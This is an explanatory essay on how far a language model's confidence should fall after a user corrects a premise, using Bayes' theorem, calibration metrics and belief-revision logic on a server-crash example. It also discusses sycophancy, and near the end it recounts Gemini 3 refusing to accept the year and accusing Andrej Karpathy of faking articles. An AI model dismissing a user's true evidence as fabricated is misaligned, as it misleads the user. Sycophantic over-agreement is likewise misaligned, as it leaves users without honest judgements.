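# How much a language model's confidence should drop after its premise is corrected

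## Premises, corrections and how a model's confidence is read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often base an answer on something the user has told them. If the user says in the next message that this information was wrong, the answer has less support, and the model's confidence in it should usually drop. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how large the drop should be, but they need experiments to measure how large it is in practice.

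Suppose a programmer whose web service keeps crashing shows a language model a line from a log file, which records that a process ran out of memory. The model replies with 90% confidence that the service has a memory leak, meaning that it keeps taking up memory without releasing it. The programmer then notices that the line came from another machine and tells the model. The model apologizes and replies, again with 90% confidence, that the real cause is an expired security certificate.

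The reply makes two mistakes, even though the model seems to take the correction well. It drops the memory leak from the diagnosis, but the programmer gave no reason to think that the service does not leak memory. Without the log line, a leak is again just one of several possible causes, but it has not been ruled out. Dropping it entirely is over-updating, which means changing a probability by more than the evidence warrants.

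The other fault is that the model gives its new answer 90% confidence. Nobody had mentioned a certificate, so the model has just moved its old certainty to a new answer. *Weaver* (2026) describes a system that stores conclusions about a user together with the memories behind each. Under its rules, contradictory evidence can undermine a conclusion without establishing the opposite, and a replacement needs its own support. A test can easily miss this fault. A researcher who records only whether the model gave up its old answer will count the certificate reply as a success, and one who records only the confidence figure will see no change.

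A model can also under-update, lowering its confidence too little. In the programmer's case, it would accept that the line came from elsewhere but stay 90% confident in the memory leak, even though the line was most of its reason for suspecting one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, lists this among its types of reasoning failure and gives a similar example. A model guesses that a web service runs on host 4 and blames the service's trouble on that host's failures. A tool's output later shows that the service is on host 2, but the model's final diagnosis is still based on host 4.

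### Correcting a premise and challenging an answer

A premise here is a statement on which a conclusion rests, whether the user supplied it or the model assumed it. A premise correction shows that such a statement was false or unsupported, which is different from telling the model that its answer is wrong. When the programmer reports that the log line came from another machine, that corrects a premise but leaves open whether the service leaks memory. Writing "it isn't a memory leak" would reject the model's answer without correcting anything about the log.

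Most experiments challenge the model's answer rather than correct a premise behind it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked small open models trivia and science questions, then followed each answer with a message, drawn at random from a prepared set, that tried to talk the model out of it. In an example from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the model is asked whether the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal. They are, but the user argues otherwise, and the model gives in on the third turn. It rates its confidence from 0 to 5 along the way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions with an added claim in favor of a particular option. None of these experiments withdraws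 a fact from which the model had been reasoning.

When a model is right and someone bluntly tells it otherwise, its confidence should hardly change, so researchers can score it by counting how often it gives in. A premise correction, however, is often true, and the user is often the person best placed to know (the programmer can see which machine the log came from). The model's confidence should then drop by a particular amount. Either keeping or changing its answer may be wrong, so researchers cannot separate good responses from bad ones by counting changed answers.

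### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' theorem supplies the size of the change. It starts from a prior, the probability of a claim before a piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. Multiply the two, divide by the overall probability of seeing the evidence, and the result is the posterior, the probability of the claim once the evidence is in:

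P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the claim (the service leaks memory) and E is the evidence (the log line). The bottom term, P(E), covers the cases where H is true and the cases where it is false:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

The update therefore depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the log line would appear equally often either way, the likelihood equals P(E) and the posterior equals the prior.

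*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies the theorem to people who consult a chatbot that tends to agree with them. A person shares a hunch, and the chatbot picks examples to fit it. The person treats each example as an independent observation and grows more confident, even if they reason perfectly. But the examples would have fitted the hunch whether or not it was true, so they don't support it. The log line has a similar problem. If the two machines are unrelated, the line would have appeared whether or not this service leaks memory, so it was never evidence about this service, and any confidence the model gained from it should be removed.

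The theorem also applies to the certificate, whose probability depends on how common expired certificates are and how well one would explain the crashes, not on the 90% once assigned to the memory leak. The certificate does become more likely when the leak becomes less likely, but the probability the leak loses is shared among all the other possible causes.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a claim because the user made it, regardless of the evidence. Researchers measure it in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, which concerns manner as much as belief. Shapira and colleagues define factual sycophancy as giving a user's bare assertion more weight than its support warrants. They judge this by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct,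 because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a guess can be right. *BASIL* (2025) quantifies the same idea by treating the user's belief as evidence and measuring how much further a model strays from the Bayesian posterior once the prompt includes that belief.

The definition by weight suits premise corrections best. A model that takes the programmer's word about the log is not being sycophantic, because the programmer is in a position to know. It would be sycophantic if it dropped the memory leak diagnosis just because the programmer sounded unhappy with it. A low rate of agreement is not necessarily good, either. When Shapira and colleagues had a user back an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the conflicting answer came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the figures were 27%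 and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct, so Opus 5 was under-updating in some of the cases where it kept its answer.

### Calibration

Bayes' theorem specifies how a probability should change, but not whether it was any good to begin with. The usual test of that is calibration, which is a property of a set of answers rather than a single one. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

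The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six at 90% confidence and four at 50%. It gets three of the six right, or 50%, a gap of 40 points, and three of the four right, or 75%, a gap of 25 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.34. The model's average confidence was 74% and its accuracy was 60%, a difference of only 14 points, because its underconfidence in the second group partly offsets its overconfidence in the first. ECE doesn't let gaps in different groups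 cancel this way. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since one or two lucky guesses could change the result substantially.

ECE has weaknesses that matter for corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it depends on how the researcher groups the answers, and that a model can bring it near zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same before and after a premise correction. Many researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which rewards a model for giving higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

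In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou tested whether models' confidence figures were consistent with the rules of probability. They found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, and that common remedies for calibration error did not fix these contradictions. Bayes' theorem relates the probabilities of different claims, so a model with inconsistent figures is not guaranteed to lower its confidence by the right amount after a correction, even if its ECE is low.

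### Ways to read a model's confidence

All of this takes for granted a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. Researchers get that number in several ways.

The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to ask for it. The figure or phrase the model gives is called verbalized confidence, and it is the only reading an ordinary user sees. It is also coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found on one of their tests that chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%. Because of this rounding, a drop of two or three points may never show in the stated figure.

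Sequence likelihood measures a model's confidence without asking the model how confident it is. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each, and the researcher takes the geometric mean of these probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. The score depends on how likely the answer is to be true, but also on how predictable its wording is. Michael and colleagues encountered an extreme case of this problem, in which a model had already written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, so the letter C was almost certain to follow whether or not it was correct.

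To measure P(True), a researcher shows the model its own answer, has it choose between "true" and "false", and records the probability it gave to "true". In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tried a variant that asks whether the information so far is enough to show that the answer is the only correct one. This is close to what a premise correction changes, since the memory leak may still be real after the log line is withdrawn. However, the conversations in the paper only add information and never retract any.

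Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its replies alone by measuring how often repeated samples agree. If they ask the same question 20 times and 14 of the replies match, the confidence is 70%. A model that makes the same mistake every time will still score 100%.

Finally, a researcher with access to the model's internals can train a small classifier on its hidden states, the numbers that it computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues built one from a two-layer network and left the language model itself untouched. They compared it with the other readings on Llama 3.1 8B, before any challenge to the answers:

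| Reading | ECE on TriviaQA (trivia) | ECE on NQ (search-engine questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4% | 24.1% |
| P(True) | 22.9% | 32.8% |
| Agreement among samples | 19.8% | 20.9% |
| Trained classifier | 5.0% | 5.2% |

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained for exactly this goal. The other readings have no consistent ranking. Sequence likelihood did far better than agreement among samples on the trivia questions, but on Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, it did worse on the same questions (24.1% against 15.0%). *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the readings can also move in different directions within one conversation. A claim that a model's confidence fell after a correction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reading fell.

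### Single answers in 2026

Work on calibration dates back to at least 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, in 2022 and found that language models' confidence carries information about whether their answers are correct. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later reported that training on human ratings had worsened the model's calibration.

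Few developers have followed that example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. In its September 2026 test of factual knowledge, Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. This rewards a model for abstaining rather than answering incorrectly, but does not check a stated probability. Scale AI, which is not one of these developers, publishes a calibration error based on models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, though it ranks the models by accuracy.

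Independent tests show that the best models can match their confidence to their accuracy well under favorable conditions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. One volunteer is too few for a reliable comparison with people, but the spread between models is hard to dismiss.

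Strong models from different developers can be overconfident or underconfident. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time with an average stated confidence of 98%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time with an average stated confidence of 89%.

Calibration errors are largest on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%), for an expected calibration error of 0.513. The forecasts were still informative, since the model solved three of the eight problems it had rated in the 80s and two of the 42 it had rated in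 the 50s. The model was predicting its future success, which differs somewhat from confidence in an answer already given.

Michael and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that their guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave an estimate of 34%, when the true chance was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, when the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not enough. Losing a premise also makes a question harder, so confidence might fall too little in that case as well, though the study did not test this.

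## How far confidence should fall, worked through an example

To calculate how far the model's confidence should fall, suppose the service's crashes have a single cause. Before the model reads any logs, the probabilities are 40% for a memory leak, 30% for an unresponsive database, 20% for an expired certificate, and 10% for all other causes combined. The probability that the service's own machine would log an out-of-memory line is 90% if the cause is a memory leak, 20% if it is the database, 10% if it is the certificate, and 20% if it is something else. These figures are illustrative, and the method works the same way with others.

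Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the probability of the line under that cause:

- Memory leak: 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36
- Database: 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06
- Certificate: 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Other: 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02

The products add up to 0.46, the overall probability of seeing the line. Dividing each product by 0.46 gives 78.3% for the leak, 13.0% for the database, 4.3% for the certificate, and 4.3% for the remaining causes combined. On these figures, the model's 90% was too high even before the programmer's correction.

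The programmer now reports that the line came from another machine. If that machine has nothing to do with the service, Bayes' theorem multiplies all four priors by the same number, which cancels out in the division, so the probabilities go back to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The leak has lost 38 percentage points but is still the most probable cause.

The programmer might instead search the right machine's log and find no such line. That is evidence too, because a leak would probably have left one. The probability of a missing line is 1 minus the probability of the line, so the products are now:

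- Memory leak: 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04
- Database: 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Certificate: 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Other: 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08

They add up to 0.54, and dividing by that total gives the leak a probability of 7.4%. The database is now the most likely answer, but at only 44.4%. A model that switched to the database would have picked the best answer, but should be much less confident in it than it was in the leak.

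Both messages correct the premise that this service's machine logged the line. Confidence should fall much further after the message that replaces the evidence with contrary evidence than after the one that only removes it.

### Jeffrey's rule

Perhaps the programmer is only 90% certain that the line is missing, because the log keeps only the last few days. Bayes' theorem in its usual form needs evidence that the reasoner is sure of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for the other cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains with one of his own examples. A gambler knows that a horse called Mudrunner runs well in mud. She looks at a cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy. Her probability that Mudrunner wins if it is muddy stays the same, and so does her probability that it wins if it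 is dry. Only the weights on mud and no mud change:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

For the log, E is "the right machine logged the line", which now has a probability of 10%. The probability of the leak is 78.3% if E is true and 7.4% if it is false, so its new probability is 0.783 × 0.1 + 0.074 × 0.9 = 0.145, or about 15%. The same calculation for the database gives 0.130 × 0.1 + 0.444 × 0.9 = 0.413, or about 41%.

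| What the model knows | Memory leak | Database | Certificate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the log | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| The right machine logged the line | 78.3% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The line came from another machine | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| The right machine did not log the line | 7.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| The line is missing, with 90% certainty | 14.5% | 41.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |

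Jeffrey's rule also covers the mix-up between machines. Before anyone looked at a log, the probability that the right machine had logged such a line was 46%. The correction returns it to 46%, so the probability of a leak becomes 0.783 × 0.46 + 0.074 × 0.54, or about 40%. Under the rule, the leak's probability can be anywhere from 7% to 78%, depending on how likely it is after the correction that the right machine logged the line.

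### What the premise contributed

Confidence should fall by as much as the premise had raised it. This is easiest to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Without the line, the odds of a leak are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. With it, they are 0.783 / 0.217, or 3.6. The line multiplied the odds by 5.4, so removing it should divide them by 5.4.

Suppose the model also has a chart in which the service's memory use climbs steadily. The chart is four times as probable if the service leaks memory as under any other cause. Given the cause, it is independent of the log line, so it multiplies the odds of a leak by four. With both the chart and the line, the odds are 3.6 × 4 = 14.4, a probability of 94%. With the chart alone, they are 0.67 × 4 = 2.67, a probability of 73%. Removing the line therefore lowers the probability of a leak by 21 points, instead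 of 38 without the chart, although it changes the odds by the same factor in both cases. A model that keeps its answer and lowers its confidence to 73% has responded correctly.

When the model stops counting the line as evidence, it should undo the line's effect on every cause, rather than share out the leak's lost probability in proportion to the other causes' earlier probabilities. While the line counted, the database was three times as probable as the certificate. Without it, the database is only one and a half times as probable, because the line had weighed most heavily against the certificate. If the model cut the leak to 40% and shared out the rest in the earlier proportions, it would put the certificate at 12% instead of 20%. Both figures are far below the 90% that the model in the opening example gave the certificate. Even if the line were missing, the certificate would rise only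 to 33%.

A wrong premise can also cast doubt on other premises. A programmer who copied a log line from the wrong machine may have copied the chart from there too. The mix-up is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own evidence or reasoning is. If it leaves a 30% chance that the chart also belongs to the other machine, the leak's probability is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 63%. The model's confidence should then drop from 94% to 63%, ten points further than losing the log line alone would justify.

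In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns from a friend that the book is a novel. The friend has said nothing about Cleopatra's children, but both beliefs lose their support because they came from the same book. How far the doubt should spread depends on what the premises have in common. If the model had fetched the chart from the right machine itself, the programmer's slip would give little reason to doubt the chart. If the log line showed the machine's name and the model overlooked it, the mistake was partly the model's own, and it has reason to recheck whatever else it read in that log.

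### Undercutting and rebutting

In philosophy, the difference between a line from the wrong machine and a line missing from the right one is the difference between an undercutting and a rebutting defeater. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes a program that draws conclusions provisionally and withdraws them when it finds a defeater, which is a reason against one of its inferences. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion. For example, the fact that an object looks red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that it is under red lights undercuts this reason, because red lights can make things of other colors look red, but it is not a reason to think the object isn't red.

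Similarly, learning that the line came from another machine undercuts the memory leak diagnosis, while a missing line rebuts it. Undercutting evidence can lower a conclusion's probability only to what it was before the premise, here 40%, but rebutting evidence can push it lower. A model that lowers the probability of a leak to 5% after hearing about the mix-up has mistaken an undercutting correction for a rebutting one.

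Pollock's program also restores what the reasoner believed earlier. In his example, an object looks red to someone, who later learns they are wearing blue-tinted glasses and then sees the object as blue. The glasses undercut the inference that it has turned blue, so the conclusion that it is red is restored. Nothing in this process produces a third color, but the model did roughly that when it brought up the certificate.

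Undercutting is hard to derive from the rules for updating probabilities. If the model was certain that the right machine had logged the line, it gave that premise a probability of 1 and its denial a probability of 0. Bayes' theorem can't then take the denial as evidence, because it would have to divide by zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision notes. The encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes a more general rule that Michael Titelbaum developed from an idea of Isaac Levi's. Under this rule, a reasoner can become less certain of things, and if its certainties shrink back to what they were at an earlier time, its probabilities also return to their earlier values. This is the formal reason for returning the probability of the leak to 40%.

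Jeffrey's rule avoids certainty but has a problem of its own, which Jonathan Weisberg pointed out in 2009. Someone glances at a jelly bean that looks red, and the probability that it is red goes up. Learning that the lighting is deceptive should lower it again. Before the glance, however, the same news would have told them nothing about the bean's color, so the lighting and the color were independent. When the glance changes only the probability of "red", Jeffrey's rule does not change the probability of deceptive lighting given that the bean is red, or the probability given that it is another color. These two probabilities were equal before the glance, so they are still equal after it. The lighting and the color therefore remain independent, and the news cannot lower the probability of red.

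A language model could get stuck in the same way. Knowing which machine a line came from does not, on its own, help determine whether the service leaks memory. If the model raised its confidence in a leak to 78% when it saw the line and kept no other record of the line's effect, learning of the mix-up would give it no reason to lower that confidence.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities. In the log example, the model should track both whether there is a leak and whether the line came from the right machine. If it allows a 5% chance of a mix-up, the probability of a leak is 0.95 × 78.3% + 0.05 × 40%, or 76%. When the programmer confirms the mix-up, only that case remains, and the probability falls to 40%. Miller also defends the Bayesian account, arguing that updating on evidence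 is only one part of learning from perception and that the other part can make the lighting relevant. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, accepts the objection and proposes a different updating rule. Wagner's solution works well for the log, but only if the model allowed for a mix-up before the programmer mentioned one.

The log line is still true after the correction, since a process did run out of memory, just not on this machine. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, says that ordinary conditioning is right only if the evidence stays as relevant to every claim as it was before. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, develops a rule for cases where a reasoner changes its view of what made a statement true. If the other machine runs a copy of the same service, a leak would probably show up there too. In that case, replacing 0.9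 with 0.6 in the original calculation and leaving the other figures alone gives a leak a probability of 0.24 / 0.34, or 71%, which is only about 8 points lower than before the correction.

### Removing a belief without adding one

Logicians have a separate theory of changing one's mind, in which a reasoner either holds a belief or doesn't, with no probabilities. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. The set can change in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it.

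The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To come to believe p, a reasoner first gives up the belief that p is false and then adds p. Between the two steps, it believes neither p nor its negation. An undercutting correction should leave the model at this midpoint about the memory leak. Under AGM's inclusion postulate, the first step, contraction, never adds a belief (K ÷ p is always part of K). The expired certificate was not in the model's belief set before the correction, so contraction could not have put it there. Adding it would have required the second step, expansion, with separate evidence.

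AGM does less well at explaining why the model should drop its belief in the leak at all. A set of beliefs closed under logic contains both "the right machine logged the line" and "the service leaks memory", but it doesn't record that the model inferred the second from the first. Removing the first therefore doesn't force the removal of the second. Under AGM, a reasoner should also give up as little as possible, which favors keeping that belief. So a reasoner can follow every AGM postulate and still make the under-updating mistake, unless some further ranking of its beliefs leads it to drop the belief in the leak.

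Belief bases solve this by storing only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently and deriving the rest. If the base contains "the right machine logged the line" and "if it logged the line, the service leaks memory", removing the first belief removes the support for a leak without implying that there isn't one. The result of a correction also depends on which beliefs the base stores. Suppose one model stores "the machine logged the line" and "the service leaks memory" as separate beliefs, and another stores "the machine logged the line" and "the machine logs the line if and only if the service leaks memory". Both models believe the same things until they learn that the machine didn't log the line. The first then still believes in the leak, while the second concludes that there isn't one.

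Programmers had a practical version of this idea before AGM. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief. When a premise fails, the program withdraws every conclusion that depended on it and has no other support. In the log example, it would withdraw the leak diagnosis if the line were its only justification and keep it if the chart were another. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, see such systems as forerunners of belief bases. The *Weaver* system keeps records of this kind for a language model. An ordinary conversation contains the log line and the diagnosis, but no record of how much of the model's confidence came from the line. Truth maintenance doesn't supply that figure either. With the chart as support, the program would keep the leak diagnosis without recording the fall in confidence from 94% to 73%.

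The most disputed AGM postulate for contraction is recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything the reasoner believed before. That seems right if the programmer withdraws the line and later finds that it did come from the right machine, because the diagnosis should then be as strong as it was before.

In other cases, recovery restores too much. Suppose the log line named process 12, so the model believed that process 12 had run out of memory and therefore that some process had. After learning of the mix-up, it gives up both beliefs. An alert then shows that some process on the right machine did run out of memory. The model has no reason to think it was process 12, but recovery brings that belief back, because contraction keeps the sentence "if some process ran out of memory, process 12 did". Similarly, in the Cleopatra case, a reliable source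 later reports that she had a child, which is no reason to believe again that she had the son and daughter described in the novel. Belief bases need not satisfy recovery. For sets closed under logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a plausible contraction that doesn't satisfy recovery as an open problem.

AGM works better for problems whose premises settle the answer, such as logic puzzles, than for diagnosis, where the premises only make an answer more likely. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, from 1988, adds degrees of belief without using probabilities. It gives each possibility a whole-number rank for how firmly the reasoner disbelieves it, with 0 meaning not at all. The reasoner believes a claim if every possibility in which the claim is false has a rank above 0, and the lowest of those ranks is how firmly the reasoner believes it.

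In the programmer's case, all four causes could start at rank 0, since none is improbable enough to dismiss. The log line raises the rank of every cause except the leak to 1, so the model believes in the leak with firmness 1. Withdrawing the line returns those ranks to 0 and leaves the question open. If the log turns out not to contain the line, the leak's rank rises to 1 instead, and the model disbelieves in the leak. If the chart also adds 1 to the other causes, the line and the chart together give the leak a firmness of 2. Withdrawing the line then reduces the firmness to 1, so the model still believes in the leak, but less firmly.

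Ranks reproduce the pattern of the probability calculation with much simpler arithmetic. But they are too coarse to separate a cause at 40% from one at 10%, so they can't be used to set how confident the model should sound. Weisberg argued in 2014 that ranking theory has the same trouble with undercutting as Jeffrey's rule. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that either theory has the problem.

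### Whether to accept the correction

So far the model has accepted the programmer's correction without question. The success postulate of AGM revision requires this, because the reasoner must always believe the new statement after revising by it. Fermé, in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, names success and recovery as the two most criticized postulates. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that AGM assumes the new information is more reliable than the old beliefs it contradicts. They call this policy "obviously not the right one in every situation".

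Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, describe a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her theory because of one experiment, and Friedman and Halpern don't think she has to. An observer may have to weigh an observation against what she already believes before accepting it. The same applies to a user's message. A programmer who has just looked at the machine's name deserves more trust than one who is recalling last week's crash.

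Logicians have proposed several weaker forms of revision. In credibility-limited revision, the reasoner accepts a statement only if it belongs to a set of credible ones, and otherwise keeps its existing beliefs. Selective revision lets the reasoner accept part of a statement. This is useful if the programmer writes, "That line came from another machine, so it can't be a memory leak." The model should accept the first half, which the programmer is in a position to know, but not the second, which doesn't follow from the first.

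The user may also hedge and write that the line *might* have come from another machine. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) study this kind of message in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. In their example, Alice believes she locked her office door, and Bob tells her it might be open. She suspends judgment without coming to believe anything new about the door. They show that a common approach, which ranks possibilities by plausibility, can't represent this change. Their logic handles it by adding the possibilities Alice had excluded to the ones she already considers.

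Ordinary probability can handle a doubtful correction without a special operation. If the model thinks there is an 80% chance that the programmer is right about the mix-up, the leak's probability is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 78.3%, or about 48%. The model can be certain that the programmer sent the message, because it is in the conversation, but what the message reports is only probable. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an unreliable sensor this way, with the reading as the observation and the state of the world inferred from it.

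The same method applies when the programmer challenges the answer. Suppose the programmer writes only "It isn't a memory leak", and is twice as likely to write this if the service doesn't leak memory as if it does. The odds of a leak then fall by half, from 3.6 to 1.8, and its probability falls from 78% to 64%. Whether this drop is fair depends entirely on whether the factor of two is right. The factor should be much larger if the programmer had just tested for leaks, and the odds shouldn't change at all if the programmer merely disliked the diagnosis.

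### When there is no earlier probability to return to

The Bayesian answer requires the conclusion's probability without the premise. The example gives that probability, 40%, at the start. In a real conversation, the programmer probably pastes the log line into the first message, so the model never considers the crashes without it and has no earlier estimate to return to.

Philosophers have found a similar difficulty in the history of science. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein found that general relativity explained the discrepancy, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. But updating on evidence that is already certain changes nothing. To say how much the discrepancy supported general relativity, we would have to know how probable the theory was without that evidence, and nobody had held the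 theory before the evidence came in.

Climenhaga argues that a probability of this kind is the degree to which one claim supports another, not a degree of belief, and does not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, the memory leak had some probability without the log line even if no one ever worked it out, so how far confidence should drop is a matter of fact, though the reasoner still has to find it. Bayesians also disagree about how much freedom a reasoner has in choosing a prior. If the model had no reason to favor any of the four causes and gave each 25%, the log line would raise the probability of a leak to 64%, and withdrawing the line would return it to 25%, not 40%.

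A reasoner that knows how strong the premise was can work backwards from its current confidence without remembering the prior. In the example, the line multiplied the odds of a leak by 5.4, so dividing the current odds of 3.6 by 5.4 gives 0.67, or 40%. A model that was at 90% before the correction, as in the opening example, would have odds of 9, and dividing by 5.4 gives 1.67, or 63%. It should stop at 63% only if other evidence justifies that much confidence. If the line was its only reason for going above 40%, it overestimated the line's strength and should return to 40%.

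The alternatives can also change. Perhaps the model had considered only the leak and the database, and adds the certificate after the programmer withdraws the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes a rule for this situation, which keeps the ratio between the old possibilities' probabilities and gives some probability to the new one. If the leak and the database are the only possibilities, weighted 40 to 30, the leak has a probability of 57%. Adding the certificate with a weight of 20 lowers that to 44%, although there is no new evidence against the leak. Part of the drop in confidence after a correction may therefore come from reconsidering the problem. A model that had left enough probability for other causes from the start would not need that part of the drop.

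With a language model, unlike a person, researchers can start a new conversation, describe the same crashes without the log line, and see how confident the model is that a memory leak caused them. That confidence is the baseline for measuring how the model responds to the correction. A model that returns exactly to the baseline is consistent, but it may still be wrong, because the baseline may be badly calibrated.

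## What models said after being told they were wrong: Gemini 3, Grok and an authorship test

The best-known case of a model rejecting a correction came about by accident, so nobody recorded a baseline. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, was trying out Google's Gemini 3 before its release and told it that the year was 2025. Its replies disputed the date, and by his account it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he showed it articles and pictures from 2025, its replies accused him of making them with generative AI and listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. When he sent it results from Google Image Search, its replies cited tiny details as signs that the thumbnails were AI-generated.

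Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With the tool on, Gemini searched the web and had, in his words, "a shocking realization that I must have been right all along". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes the model as astonished and says it apologized for its earlier behavior.

The corrected premise was the model's assumption that it was not yet 2025, which had led it to conclude that the articles were fake. It first gave the correction no weight and then accepted it completely. Karpathy reported no probabilities, so the model's wording is the only guide to its confidence. He also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. If those instructions gave an old date, the model had some evidence for its assumption.

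### What the model should have believed about the date

A model can estimate the date without a clock by using information about how companies release models. Its training data ends some months before its release, and people keep using it long afterwards. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the release dates of several dozen models beside their developers' declared training cutoffs. For the 22 models with a single declared cutoff, the median gap between cutoff and release is between seven and eight months.

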